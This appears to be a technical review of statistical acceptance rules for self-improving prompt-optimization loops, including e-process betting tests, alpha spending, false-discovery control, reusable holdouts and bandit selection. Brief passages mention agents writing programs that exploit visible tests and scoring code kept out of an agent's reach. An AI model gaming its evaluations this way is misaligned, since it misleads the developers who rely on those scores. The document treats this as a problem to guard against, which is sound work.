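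The right threshold can change a lot during a single run. In a pilot by Hu and Tang on sorting questions by type, the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction raised the score by an average of 5.6 points, with a spread of 8.6. Later rewrites lowered it by an average of 9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. With independent noise of 8 points, the threshold would rise from −4.8 in the first round to +11.9 afterwards.

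When candidates share some of their measurement error, the leader's expected true gain also depends on how the others scored. Suppose half of the noise variance is shared in the earlier example, where μ = −2, s = 3 and the noise is 8. If four candidates all score 10 points above the incumbent, the likeliest explanation is that the incumbent did badly on these tasks, and each candidate's expected true gain is −1.4. If one candidate scores +10 and the other three score −6, the leader's expected true gain is +0.6. Only the second result justifies a promotion, although the leader's measured gain is the same in both.

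To use the rule, a developer has to estimate μ and s, which means scoring many earlier candidates on a large held-out set. Errors in those estimates can lead to bad decisions. When its estimate of s fell to zero, an early version of Hu and Tang's rule promoted candidates that had scored lower than the incumbent, so they added a requirement that the measured gain also be positive. The rule also accounts only for the next round, not for how a promotion affects later proposals.

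### Why a significance level is a different rule

A significance test estimates how often a candidate with no real gain would score this well by luck. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of about 1.645 × e, whatever the values of μ and s. The table compares that requirement with the Bayes threshold for independent noise when proposals change the score by an average of −2 points. The task counts are based on an assumed v of about 0.1.

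| Tasks | Noise e | 5% test | Bayes, s = 3 | Bayes, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 points | 13.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 4 points | 6.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 2 points | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With 16 tasks and a spread of 3, the two rules give nearly the same threshold, but only by coincidence. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the test's requirement and cuts the Bayes threshold to a quarter. A wider spread of true effects also lowers the Bayes threshold, because a high score is then more likely to come from a good candidate.

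Companies that test changes to their products face the same choice. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) estimates the spread of true effects in one such testing program and finds that the most profitable p-value cutoff is closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the change had no effect. A one-sided cutoff of 0.5 is the same as greedy acceptance. In a simulated example, a program using the 0.05 cutoff could miss nearly 80% of the available returns. The 0.05 cutoff suits a program in which few changes help, and Hu and Tang's loops were much closer to that case after the first rewrite.

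### Fresh tasks and slow decline

Under the same model, greedy acceptance can lower performance over many rounds. Suppose the loop draws a fresh selection set each round and every candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by the same amount, |μ|. Greedy acceptance still promotes a candidate whenever one outscores the incumbent by chance. If this happens with probability p in each round, expected performance falls by |μ| × p per round. Every promotion still shows a measured gain, since greedy acceptance requires one.

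Suppose every candidate is 2 points worse than the current version, v = 0.1, and half of the noise variance is shared. With four candidates and 16 tasks, the чance p of promoting a worse candidate is 71%, and the expected loss is 1.4 points per round. With 256 tasks, p falls to 37% and the loss to 0.7 points. Testing one candidate instead of four on 16 tasks lowers p to 40%, because there are fewer chances for a lucky score.

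The decline would probably slow in practice, because a worse prompt is easier to improve. The calculation assumes that new candidates stay 2 points worse than the incumbent, however bad the incumbent becomes. Hu and Tang compare the result to the chance spread of slightly harmful mutations in population genetics.

The Bayes rule prevents this decline by refusing to promote anything when all proposals are harmful. Where a few proposals do help, it can still bring progress almost to a halt. With independent noise, the threshold lies this many standard deviations above the average measured gain:

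−μ × √(s² + e²) / s²

In the earlier example, the threshold is 1.9 standard deviations above average. A run of 20 rounds with four candidates each produces 80 candidates, and the highest score is unlikely to be much more than √(2 ln 80), or 3.0, standard deviations above average. If a better incumbent makes improvement harder, so that μ falls from −2 to −4, the threshold rises to 3.8 and the loop almost never promotes anything. Reducing the noise from 8 points to 2, which takes 16 times as many tasks, lowers the threshold to 1.6. Hu and Tang treat this as a rough guide to where a loop stalls, since μ and s change during a run.

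### Reused tasks and the inflated incumbent

The formulas above no longer hold when a loop reuses its selection set, as most do. If the agent promotes a prompt partly because of a lucky score on those tasks, it compares later candidates with that same score. The error in a candidate's measured gain is the candidate's score error minus the incumbent's, so the incumbent's luck lowers the measured gain of every later candidate.

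Suppose the incumbent scores 70% on the selection set but has a true success rate of 62%. If a candidate scores its true rate of 65%, the agent rejects it and misses a real improvement of 3 points. The incumbent's inflated score can also prevent a mistake. A candidate with a true rate of 59% that scores 64% by luck would have beaten the incumbent if the incumbent had scored its true 62%.

This is also lock-in, but the agent still tests good candidates and rejects them because they can't match a lucky score.

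The size of the hurdle depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the candidates inherit. If the 65% candidate keeps the wording that happened to suit these tasks, it may have the same 8 points of inflation, score 73%, and be promoted. A proposer that sees failures from the selection set can also write instructions that fit those tasks and little else. Hu and Tang's model does not establish whether, on balance, the incumbent's inflated score helps or harms a loop.

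Older work on evolutionary search found that overvaluing the current version can be a net benefit in a simpler setting. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* (Arnold and Beyer, 2001) studied a search that makes one random change at a time and keeps it if the noisy score improves. If the search never re-scores the version it has kept, that version becomes overvalued and long periods pass without an accepted change. Expected progress is still never negative, and with well-chosen step sizes it is at least as fast as when the search re-scores the current version every time. Small measured gains are often noise, and the overvalued score screens many of them out.

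However, Arnold and Beyer calculated that the overvaluation is higher than ideal, so re-scoring the incumbent occasionally may work better than always or never doing so. They also found a problem in searches that adjust their own step size. A standard rule makes smaller changes when fewer than a fifth of attempts succeed. With high noise and an overvalued incumbent, smaller changes can succeed even less often, so the rule keeps shrinking them. After step 500 of one simulated run, only two steps brought a real gain. A proposer that makes smaller edits after each rejection could get stuck in the same way.

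In Arnold and Beyer's search, every evaluation has new noise, so scoring the incumbent again corrects a lucky result. In a prompt loop, much of the luck comes from which tasks are in the selection set. Running the incumbent again on the same 16 tasks removes only the luck that comes from random variation in the model's answers. Removing the rest requires new tasks, but they also remove the incumbent's inflated score, which was keeping out some harmful candidates. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new tasks every round, the final gain was no higher.

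## Theory: tests that can justify a promotion

Significance tests, unlike the Bayes threshold, need no estimates from earlier proposals. Their error guarantee depends instead on how the agent gathered the results.

### One look at a fixed number of tasks

Suppose the incumbent and a candidate attempt the same 40 tasks. They get the same result on 28 and differ on 12, of which the candidate alone solves 9 and the incumbent alone solves 3. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, drops the 28 ties, since they favour neither prompt. If the two prompts are equally good, each differing task is like the toss of a fair coin. In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability of at least 9 heads in 12 tosses:

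(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 7.3%

At the 5% level, the agent keeps the incumbent. With 10 wins out of 12, the p-value would be 1.9% and the agent would promote the candidate. Greedy acceptance would promote it with 7 wins.

The 5% limit applies if the agent chooses the number of tasks in advance and runs the test once. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that an agent can't simply add ten more tasks and test again if it narrowly misses the threshold.

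### What repeated checking does

An agent can save money by calculating the p-value after each task and stopping as soon as it drops below 5%, but this makes it more likely to promote a candidate that is no better than the current prompt. Suppose the two prompts are equally good. The candidate passes if it wins the first five differing tasks, which has a probability of 1 in 32 and gives a p-value of 3.1%. If it doesn't, it can still pass by winning seven of the first eight, nine of the first 11, and so on. The probability that it passes at some point in the first 20 differing tasks is 9.9%, compared with 2.1% for a single test after the twentieth. If the agent never runs out of tasks, the p-value is certain to drop below 5% eventually, and the agent will promote the candidate.

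The same thing happens when an agent revises an answer until a checker accepts it. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability of a wrong pass. If each check has at least a 1% chance of wrongly passing an answer, regardless of what happened before, then the chance of at least one wrong pass in 100 checks is at least 63%.

### Betting on the candidate

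PACE, the acceptance rule that ZayxShawn proposed, lets the agent check after every task without this problem. It treats the comparison as a series of bets. The agent starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate in each task. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. The agent promotes the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20, and keeps the incumbent if the tasks run out first.

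If the candidate has no real advantage, it wins each differing task with a probability of at most one half. At exactly one half, the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

so the bet is fair, and at any lower probability it loses money on average. No stopping rule can turn a series of fair or losing bets into a profit, so average wealth when the agent stops is at most 1. Let P be the probability that wealth reaches 20. Those runs alone contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and the other runs can't bring it down because wealth is never negative. Therefore 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%.

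This argument is a form of Ville's inequality, and statisticians call such a running total an e-process. For a different error level α, the agent promotes when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% limit.

Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5 to the power 8 is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. The table compares these requirements with those of a single McNemar test at the 5% level.

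| Incumbent-only successes | Wins needed, one McNemar test | Wins needed, PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

The test requires the extra wins because it allows stopping at any time. A candidate with no real advantage has only a 2.1% chance of promotion over the first 20 differing tasks, compared with 9.9% under the repeated McNemar test. A clearly better candidate can also be promoted early, which makes the remaining evaluations unnecessary.

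### Small gains and the size of the bet

One loss halves the agent's wealth, and it takes about 1.7 wins to make that up. The break-even share of wins, w, solves

1.5^w × 0.5^(1 − w) = 1

which gives 63%. A candidate that wins a smaller share of the differing tasks tends to lose wealth, even if it is truly better.

Suppose 12% of tasks are solved only by the candidate and 8% only by the incumbent. The real gain is 4 points, but the candidate wins only 60% of the tasks on which the two differ. In a selection set of 40 tasks, they will differ on about eight, and the candidate must win all of these to be promoted, a 1.7% chance. ZayxShawn recommends a larger task budget or a less strict error level when gains are likely to be small. With this bet, however, the candidate would be promoted at most 49% of the time even with unlimited tasks. If the rates were 11% and 9%, a real gain of 2 points,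 the limit would be 16%.

A smaller bet works better for detecting small improvements. If the agent stakes a fifth of its wealth, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, and the break-even share falls to 55%. With a candidate that wins 60% of differing tasks, wealth should reach 20 after about 150 of them, or 750 tasks in total. The smaller bet delays the promotion of an obviously better candidate, which needs 17 straight wins instead of eight.

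Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use the same mathematics in *E-valuator* to spot agent runs that are going wrong. They explain that evidence grows fastest, on a logarithmic scale, when each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the result if the effect is real divided by its probability if it isn't. For a candidate that wins 60% of differing tasks, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a win and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a loss. The best stake is therefore one fifth, but choosing it requires knowing the 60% win rate in advance.

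Adaptive betting sets each stake from the results so far. An agent might start with small bets and raise them if the candidate keeps winning. The 5% guarantee still holds because the agent fixes each stake before seeing the next result, so every bet on a worthless candidate is still fair or losing. Wu and colleagues describe another approach that divides the starting wealth among several accounts with different fixed stakes. In one of their experiments, the stakes are 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, and the agent promotes when the combined wealth is high enough. Eight straight wins are still enough to reach a wealth of 20, and the accounts with small stakes can keep growing when the candidate wins less often. The agent must count all the accounts, because choosing the most successful one afterwards would again select a lucky score.

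Adaptive bets remove the fixed 63% barrier, but small gains still need hundreds of tasks.

### One decision and a whole run

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn states that the guarantee covers one decision, not a whole run. An agent that tests 100 worthless candidates can therefore expect up to five false promotions. If the tests were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance of a false promotion, the chance of at least one false promotion would be 99.4%.

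Rules that check each edit separately can also miss harm that builds up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that allowed two attempts at each task and rejected any edit that broke a previously solved one. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed this check while small interactions between them accumulated. Performance dropped by 14% after the sixth, although no single edit had violated the rule. That system used no significance test, but testing each edit against the latest incumbent would miss the same kind of harm if every loss was too small to detect.

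One way to control errors across a run is alpha spending. The developer sets a total error budget, δ, and gives each test a share of it. The k-th test might get

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to δ over an endless series of tests. The probability of at least one false promotion can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each test, so it is at most δ for the whole run, even if the tests aren't independent. Wu and colleagues add that every promotion is then a real improvement with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the evaluation target stays the same.

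With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and requires a wealth of 40, which takes ten straight wins with PACE's bet. The tenth test requires a wealth of 2,200 and 19 straight wins, and the hundredth requires 31 straight wins. A good candidate that arrives late may therefore fail even though it would have passed in the first round. Failed and interrupted tests also use up part of δ, so the agent must record each test before seeing its results. If a restart reset the count, the agent could use the same part of δ twice. For this reason, Wu and colleagues keep the accounting and the scoring code where the agent can't edit them.

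### Allowing a share of mistakes

A developer who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to limit the share of promotions that are mistakes. Statisticians call this false-discovery control, and an online version decides on each candidate as it arrives. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces an online rule of this kind for self-improving agents, called TRUST. Under TRUST, a promotion is false if it lowers real performance by at least a chosen margin.

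Suppose the developer allows an expected 10% of promotions to be false and plans 20 rounds. By default, each round costs 0.5% of error budget. The level for a round is this cost multiplied by one plus the number of earlier promotions:

| Earlier promotions | Test level | Wealth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 40 |

The tests become easier to pass because one false promotion out of five is a smaller share than one out of one. If the fifth promotion is false, it adds at most one fifth to the final share of false promotions. The probability of a false promotion at that point is at most 2.5%, so its expected contribution is at most 0.5%, the amount budgeted for each round. Over 20 rounds, these amounts add up to the 10% limit.

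A language model can read the history and give promising candidates a larger share of the budget. The guarantee still holds because the rule fixes each level before the new results arrive. Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on three benchmarks with two models and report that, on average, 2.8% of its accepted updates were inferior, compared with 45.6% for greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn had tried another online false-discovery rule and dropped it because it sometimes missed the one real improvement available.

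The margin makes it easier for TRUST to promote useful changes, but it permits slow decline. With a margin of one percentage point, ten promotions that each lower performance by 0.9 points would lower it by 9 points in total, and none of them would count as a mistake. Researchers who study medical prediction models call this problem bio-creep.

### Picking the winner before the test

An agent that writes several candidates may test only the one with the highest score. If it chooses and tests on the same tasks, the test result includes the luck that helped the candidate win. Suppose 100 worthless candidates each differ from the incumbent on eight tasks. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. If their results are independent, there is a 32% chance that at least one will. The agent has in effect run 100 tests, even if it reports only one at the 5% level.

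The agent can avoid this by choosing the leading candidate on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Wu and colleagues require the agent to freeze the chosen candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule before drawing any test results. The agent can also divide the error level by the number of candidates. With four candidates, each then needs a wealth of 80, or 11 straight wins with PACE's bet. This lets the agent use the same tasks for all four, but makes small gains even harder to detect.

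### Reusing the tasks

Reusing the same tasks in a later round can fail in a similar way, because the prompts may by then be fitted to those tasks. A candidate can then win more than half of the selection-set tasks where the results differ without being better on other tasks. The bets are no longer fair, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to performance on new tasks.

In an extreme case, the proposer copies the answers to all 40 selection tasks into the prompt. The prompt really is better on those tasks, so a positive test result would be correct. Wu and colleagues prove that new random draws from a fixed pool can support a valid test even when tasks repeat, but the conclusion applies only to that pool. ZayxShawn argues that a strict test for each decision limits the damage in practice, but treats this as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't cover.

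TRUST corrects for reuse by raising the score a candidate must beat when tasks may have appeared before. Before each draw, it calculates the chance of getting a used task, multiplies it by a correction β, and adds the result to that score. If all tasks have appeared before, the full correction applies. The developer must choose β, and the guarantee holds only if the bias from reuse is no larger than β allows. TRUST scales score differences to run from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to 1, so a bias of 4 percentage points needs a β of at least 0.02. TRUST does not measure the bias directly, and a β that is too high blocks real improvements.

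### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another solution, the reusable holdout. The agent has a working set that it can study freely and a holdout set that only a separate program can see. When the agent asks for a candidate's score, the program compares the candidate's results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the working-set score, which the agent already knew. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

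Suppose a candidate scores 70% on the working set and 69% on the holdout. With a threshold of 4 points, the program would usually return 70% and reveal almost nothing about the holdout tasks. If the holdout score were 58%, the program might return 59%, and the agent would learn that the candidate had overfitted.

The holdout can support many more queries than an ordinary test set because most answers reveal very little about it. Answers reveal more when the program detects a disagreement between the working-set and holdout scores, so it allows only a limited number of these. A proposer that keeps fitting the working set can reach the limit quickly, and the developer then needs new tasks. The holdout must also be large. In a set of 40, one task changes the score by 2.5 points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide a 2-point improvement. Close agreement between the working-set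 and holdout scores doesn't prove an improvement, so the agent still needs a promotion rule.

ZayxShawn notes that drawing a new holdout every round would also restore validity, but agents seldom have a steady supply of new labelled tasks.

### Certificates in SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines alpha spending with a correction for changes in the agent's own data. The design, called SEA, keeps the base model frozen and stores a certificate for every round, which is an audit record of the decision, the measurements behind it, and the amount taken from a fixed error budget.

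To test a harness edit, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower confidence limit for the gain, using a method that remains valid under repeated checking. The level of this limit becomes stricter with each test so that the total stays within the budget. SEA then applies a penalty:

adjusted limit = lower limit for the gain − sensitivity × distance between the two sets of scores

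An edit passes if the adjusted limit is above a small permitted loss. For example, if the lower limit is 3 points, the distance is 10 points and the sensitivity is 0.2, the penalty is 2 points and the adjusted limit is 1 point. The penalty is needed because a new harness can change which situations the agent meets later. For instance, an edit that makes the agent search more files also changes the material on which it will judge its next edit.

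The sensitivity should describe how strongly such changes affect future data, and the developer must know an upper limit for it. SEA also widens its confidence limit when the incumbent's scores seem to drift, but the drift test comes from work on changes that the agent didn't cause. Sengupta states that each statistical component has a published proof, but that the combination has not been proved safe. The agent may also reject edits indefinitely.

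SEA's coding results provide little evidence about this promotion test, because Sengupta left it out of the live runs to save time. In those runs, other parts of the system raised the number of solved issues from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, each in a single run.

### Measuring performance after a search

A developer may also want to know how well the result of a finished search will perform. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN for this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. SIREN starts with a frozen shortlist of prompts and a pool of tasks that the search never used. In the main experiments, it splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure the weighted performance. It then averages the ten results.

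The confidence interval has to include two sources of uncertainty, because a task can change both the measured scores and which prompts get the most weight. SIREN estimates both effects for each task, then gives the tasks random weights 2,000 times to see how much the average varies, without having to repeat the search.

In each split, SIREN spreads weight smoothly across the prompts in proportion to exp(score/τ), where a smaller τ gives the top-scoring prompt more weight. If it picked only the top prompt, a single task could switch the winner when two prompts were nearly tied, and the resulting jump would make the usual formulas for uncertainty fail. In simulations with near ties, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the top prompt was picked outright, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

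Because of the smooth weights, SIREN also measures the expected performance of an agent that picks prompts at random, using the weights as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, so prompts that score 0.60 and 0.50 get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, and SIREN would report about 55%. A developer who plans to use only the better prompt needs that prompt's expected score instead. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average error was 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the plain score of the winning prompt. The shortlists held six or ten prompts and the evaluation pools held over 1,000 questions, so a prompt was less likely to win by luck than in a loop with 16 tasks.

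SIREN's theory assumes independently drawn tasks, a large pool, and a shortlist that doesn't depend on that pool. If the agent uses the report to write new candidates, the pool becomes part of the search and the next report loses its guarantee. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended search to future work.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

A statistical test cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model judge prefers long, confident replies, and a candidate produces them without solving more requests. If the judge favors the candidate on 90% of the tasks where it rates the candidate and the current version differently, PACE would typically promote the candidate after about ten such tasks. Running more tasks would only strengthen the evidence that the judge prefers the candidate's replies.

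Finding this error requires information from outside the score, such as human labels or hidden tests. Cho and Sun use known failures. In a coding task, their method collects wrong programs that scored well on the visible tests and ranks each new program's score against theirs. A score of 0.8 is weak evidence that a program is correct if many failures also reached 0.8. This works only if later failures don't tend to score higher than the collected ones, which may stop being true once an agent starts writing programs that exploit the visible tests.

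## Experiments on which variants get tested

Every candidate needs some trials before an agent can decide whether to promote it. A bandit algorithm can choose which candidate to test next, or the language model can choose after seeing the results so far. Researchers have tested both methods, as well as a hybrid in which the bandit chooses and the model can overrule it.

### Thirty prompts and 150 trials

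Shi and colleagues tested whether best-arm rules find better prompts than dividing trials equally among the prompts does. For each task, a language model wrote 30 prompts, and each selection method could use 150 trials, an average of five per prompt. They then measured the accuracy of the chosen prompt and repeated the process 20 times. They focused on 12 of 47 tasks, leaving out those on which every prompt did very well or very badly.

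Two of their methods were successive halving and continuous rejection, which can drop a weak prompt after any trial instead of waiting for the end of a round. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the prompts chosen by successive halving were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by equal division and 5% more accurate than those chosen by UCB1. For continuous rejection, the gains were 12% and 3%. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain raises an accuracy of 50% to 57.5%. Results with Meta's open model Llama 2 were similar.

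Halving drops prompts on very little evidence. With 30 prompts and five rounds of 30 trials, it runs each prompt once in the first round and then drops half, so a single failure can eliminate a good prompt. The method probably works here because the list contains some very poor prompts and several good ones, so it can lose the best prompt and still finish with one nearly as good.

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. At 10 trials per prompt, continuous rejection was 9.7% ahead of equal division, but at 30 trials per prompt all the methods did about equally well. Shi and colleagues conclude that every method can find the best prompt with that many trials. But a success rate near 50% measured on 30 trials has a typical error of 9 points, which is too large to distinguish prompts with similar success rates. It seems more likely that the leading prompts were about equally good, so it hardly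 mattered which one a method picked.

Two further methods share results between prompts with similar embeddings. One sorts the prompts into clusters, finds the best cluster and then searches inside it. The other trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. Both can work with 150 prompts and 100 trials, too few to test every prompt once. With GPT-3.5, the clustering method beat two earlier embedding-based methods by 21% and 38%, and the prediction method beat them by 28% and 45%. Prompts in the same cluster tended to perform alike, though a single model had written all of them for the same task.

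An agent can also use trials to choose the worked examples in its prompt. There are 230,300 ways to pick four examples from a set of 50, and Shi and colleagues allowed 100 trials. They ranked four methods on each of 12 tasks. A bandit method for finding good combinations had an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.83 for dividing the trials equally.

All of these tests start with a list of prompts written beforehand. Shi and colleagues also tested their methods inside ProTeGi, which criticises earlier prompts and writes ten new ones in each of three rounds, with 50 trials per round. Averaged over the 12 tasks, final accuracy was 64% with ProTeGi's own UCB rule, 69% with continuous rejection and 73% with the method that predicts scores. Continuous rejection did better than UCB on nine tasks and worse on two. Results on single tasks varied between runs, often by more than 10 points with UCB.

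### Letting a model judge pairs of prompts

Those methods need an answer key or some other score for every trial. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge model, which reads two prompts' replies to the same request and picks the better reply.

Their optimizer, PDO, has to decide which two prompts should meet next. It keeps a Beta belief about who wins for each pair, much as Thompson sampling does for each variant, and chooses a pair in these steps:

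1. It shortlists the prompts that could still turn out to beat the most rivals, judging by the high end of each plausible range.
2. It draws a random win rate from each of their beliefs and takes the prompt that beats the most rivals in that draw.
3. It looks at the rivals which that prompt hasn't clearly beaten, draws again, and picks the one with the highest win rate against it.

Most duels therefore compare strong prompts whose ranking is still uncertain. The final choice is the prompt that wins more than half its duels against the largest number of rivals. This rule still gives an answer when preferences are circular, although several prompts may tie.

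On 13 of 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, PDO's choices were more accurate than those of four alternatives that had no answer key. On a task that involves tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, PDO's accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 54.3% for the best alternative.

The judge did badly on a task about recognising geometric shapes. The prompt PDO chose scored 59.8%, while the one chosen from the same candidates with an answer key scored 71.2%. To find out why, Wu, Verma and colleagues ran the duels on 20 prompts of known accuracy. With a perfect judge, the most accurate prompt took the lead by the fourth round. With the real judge, the leading prompt on the shapes task stayed around sixth to eighth in accuracy, however many rounds PDO ran. With true answers for 30% of the examples, the leading prompt ranked about third, and with true answers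 for half, it ranked first or second.

Wu, Verma and colleagues also tested how much the choice of pairs matters. They used questions from web searches, with 50 starting prompts and 50 duels per round, and averaged the results over 30 runs. PDO found better prompts sooner than random pairing did. Fifty prompts form 1,225 pairs, so over 30 rounds random pairing gives each pair little more than one duel on average. PDO also beat SPO, which keeps one incumbent and replaces it whenever a challenger wins. On questions asking for a description, PDO scored 4.59 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for SPO.

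The same Llama model wrote the prompts, judged the duels and gave the final marks, and it had a reference answer only for the final marks. Part of the gain in these web-search scores may therefore come from prompts that lead to answers this model tends to rate highly.

In seven of eight comparisons, asking the judge to choose between two replies led to a better prompt than asking it to score each reply separately. On the reasoning tasks, two prompts often give the same answer, so the judge has to compare their reasoning, which it does less reliably. Counting a win decided this way as 0.7 to 0.3 instead of 1 to 0 generally helped PDO find good prompts sooner.

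### Choosing what to rewrite

An agent that writes its own candidate prompts also has to choose what to base them on. At regular intervals, PDO rewrites its current leading prompt and adds the result to the list of candidates. This assumes that a small edit to a good prompt usually gives another good prompt.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, creates new variants from more than one parent prompt. It records each prompt's score on every validation task and keeps the prompts that have the top score, or tie for it, on at least one task. It then discards any prompt if another also has the top score on all the same tasks. It picks a parent at random from the rest, favoring prompts that lead on more tasks.

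Suppose prompt A solves 70 of 100 questions and prompt B solves 60, including ten that A gets wrong. A search that always rewrites the top scorer would ignore B. GEPA favours prompts that lead on individual questions, so it picks B fairly often, and a rewrite of B may keep what helps on those ten. This rule can also favour a prompt that leads on a question because of one lucky answer.

To write a candidate, GEPA runs the parent on a few tasks. It gives a language model the record of each attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls and any feedback, such as an error message. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the instruction. GEPA then tries the new version on the same few tasks, and runs it on the full validation set only if it does better than the parent.

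*Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose which writing technique a proposer applies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to act as an expert. An earlier system let the language model decide which techniques to apply, although some of them can make a prompt worse. The new method, OPTS, records the results of each technique and uses them to choose between techniques. Adding OPTS to an existing prompt optimizer, EvoPrompt, improved its performance on BIG-Bench Hard in tests with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Thompson sampling did best overall of the three selection methods tested.

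Choosing among techniques for writing prompts gives the bandit algorithm a fixed list of options even though the prompts keep changing. A new prompt has no results yet, but the technique used to write it may already have dozens. Those results could still be misleading, because a technique that improved a poor early prompt may not help a good later one.

### When scoring costs more than writing

Researchers usually judge prompt optimizers by the number of model calls they need. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *TextBO*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many businesses, because a model can write an advertisement in minutes, but finding out whether it works takes a survey or a live test lasting days or weeks.

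The TextBO method does most of its searching before each real evaluation. A critic model first summarizes what has worked, based on all the earlier advertisements and their scores. TextBO then makes several edits to the current prompt and produces an advertisement from each. The critic uses its summary to predict which advertisement will do best, and the prompt that produced it becomes the new starting point. After a few such steps, TextBO submits one advertisement for a real evaluation. With eight edits per step and three steps, it would write 24 advertisements and submit only one.

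Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that, under certain assumptions, choosing the best of N edits by the critic's predictions tends to move the prompt in the same direction as an upper-confidence-bound rule whose weight on uncertainty grows in proportion to √(ln N). The highest of N random draws from a bell curve rises at a similar rate, and rises further when the curve is wide, so picking the top prediction favours directions in which the critic's predictions vary a lot. Exploration therefore increases slowly with the number of edits. Going from four edits to 16 raises √(ln N) from 1.18 to 1.67.

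In eight advertising scenarios, TextBO got better results per evaluation than GEPA and than a simpler method that picks the best of several outputs. Adding TextBO's multi-step editing to GEPA improved GEPA's results on three benchmarks, including question answering across several documents. In the advertising tests, language models played the customers, using profiles from a survey dataset. These simulated customers may be easier for a critic model to predict than real ones. An edit the critic rejects also never gets a real score, so the agent can't find out if the critic was wrong.

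### Models that stop trying the best option

An agent can also ask the language model what to try next instead of using a bandit algorithm. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* with a game that has five buttons. One button pays off 60% of the time, and the other four each pay off 40% of the time. The model reads the rules and the results so far, picks a button, and usually repeats this for 100 rounds.

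One experiment tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many versions of a prompt for a task in which the model repeatedly chose a button to press and received a payoff. Some versions hinted that the model should explore, some replaced the raw list of results with the number of presses and average payoff for each button, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The main measure was the share of runs in which the model never pressed the best button during the second half. GPT-4 did better than the other two models. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

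| Method | Runs that dropped the best button | Presses on the button with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, averages only | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, averages, hint and reasoning | 0% | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 dropped the best button about as often as greedy choice did, but for a different reason. It pressed the button with the best average only about half the time and tended to stay with one button for several rounds regardless of the averages. Giving it the averages without a hint or reasoning made it almost perfectly greedy, which didn't help. In a longer test of 500 presses, GPT-4 with the basic prompt dropped the best button early in more than 60% of runs.

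This problem did not show in total reward in the shorter runs. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a bad button and 1 means always pressing the best one, the median reward after 100 presses was 0.63 for the basic prompt, 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling. Some runs settled on the best button by chance and used no presses on exploration, while the others settled on a worse button and never recovered. By 500 presses, GPT-4's average reward was well below that of both algorithms.

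Prompts that asked the model for a probability for each button, instead of a single choice, had the opposite effect. The model stopped dropping the best button but never narrowed its choices. In two such versions, even the least-used button got 8% to 10% of the presses, compared with 20% under an equal split. This reduced reward in longer runs.

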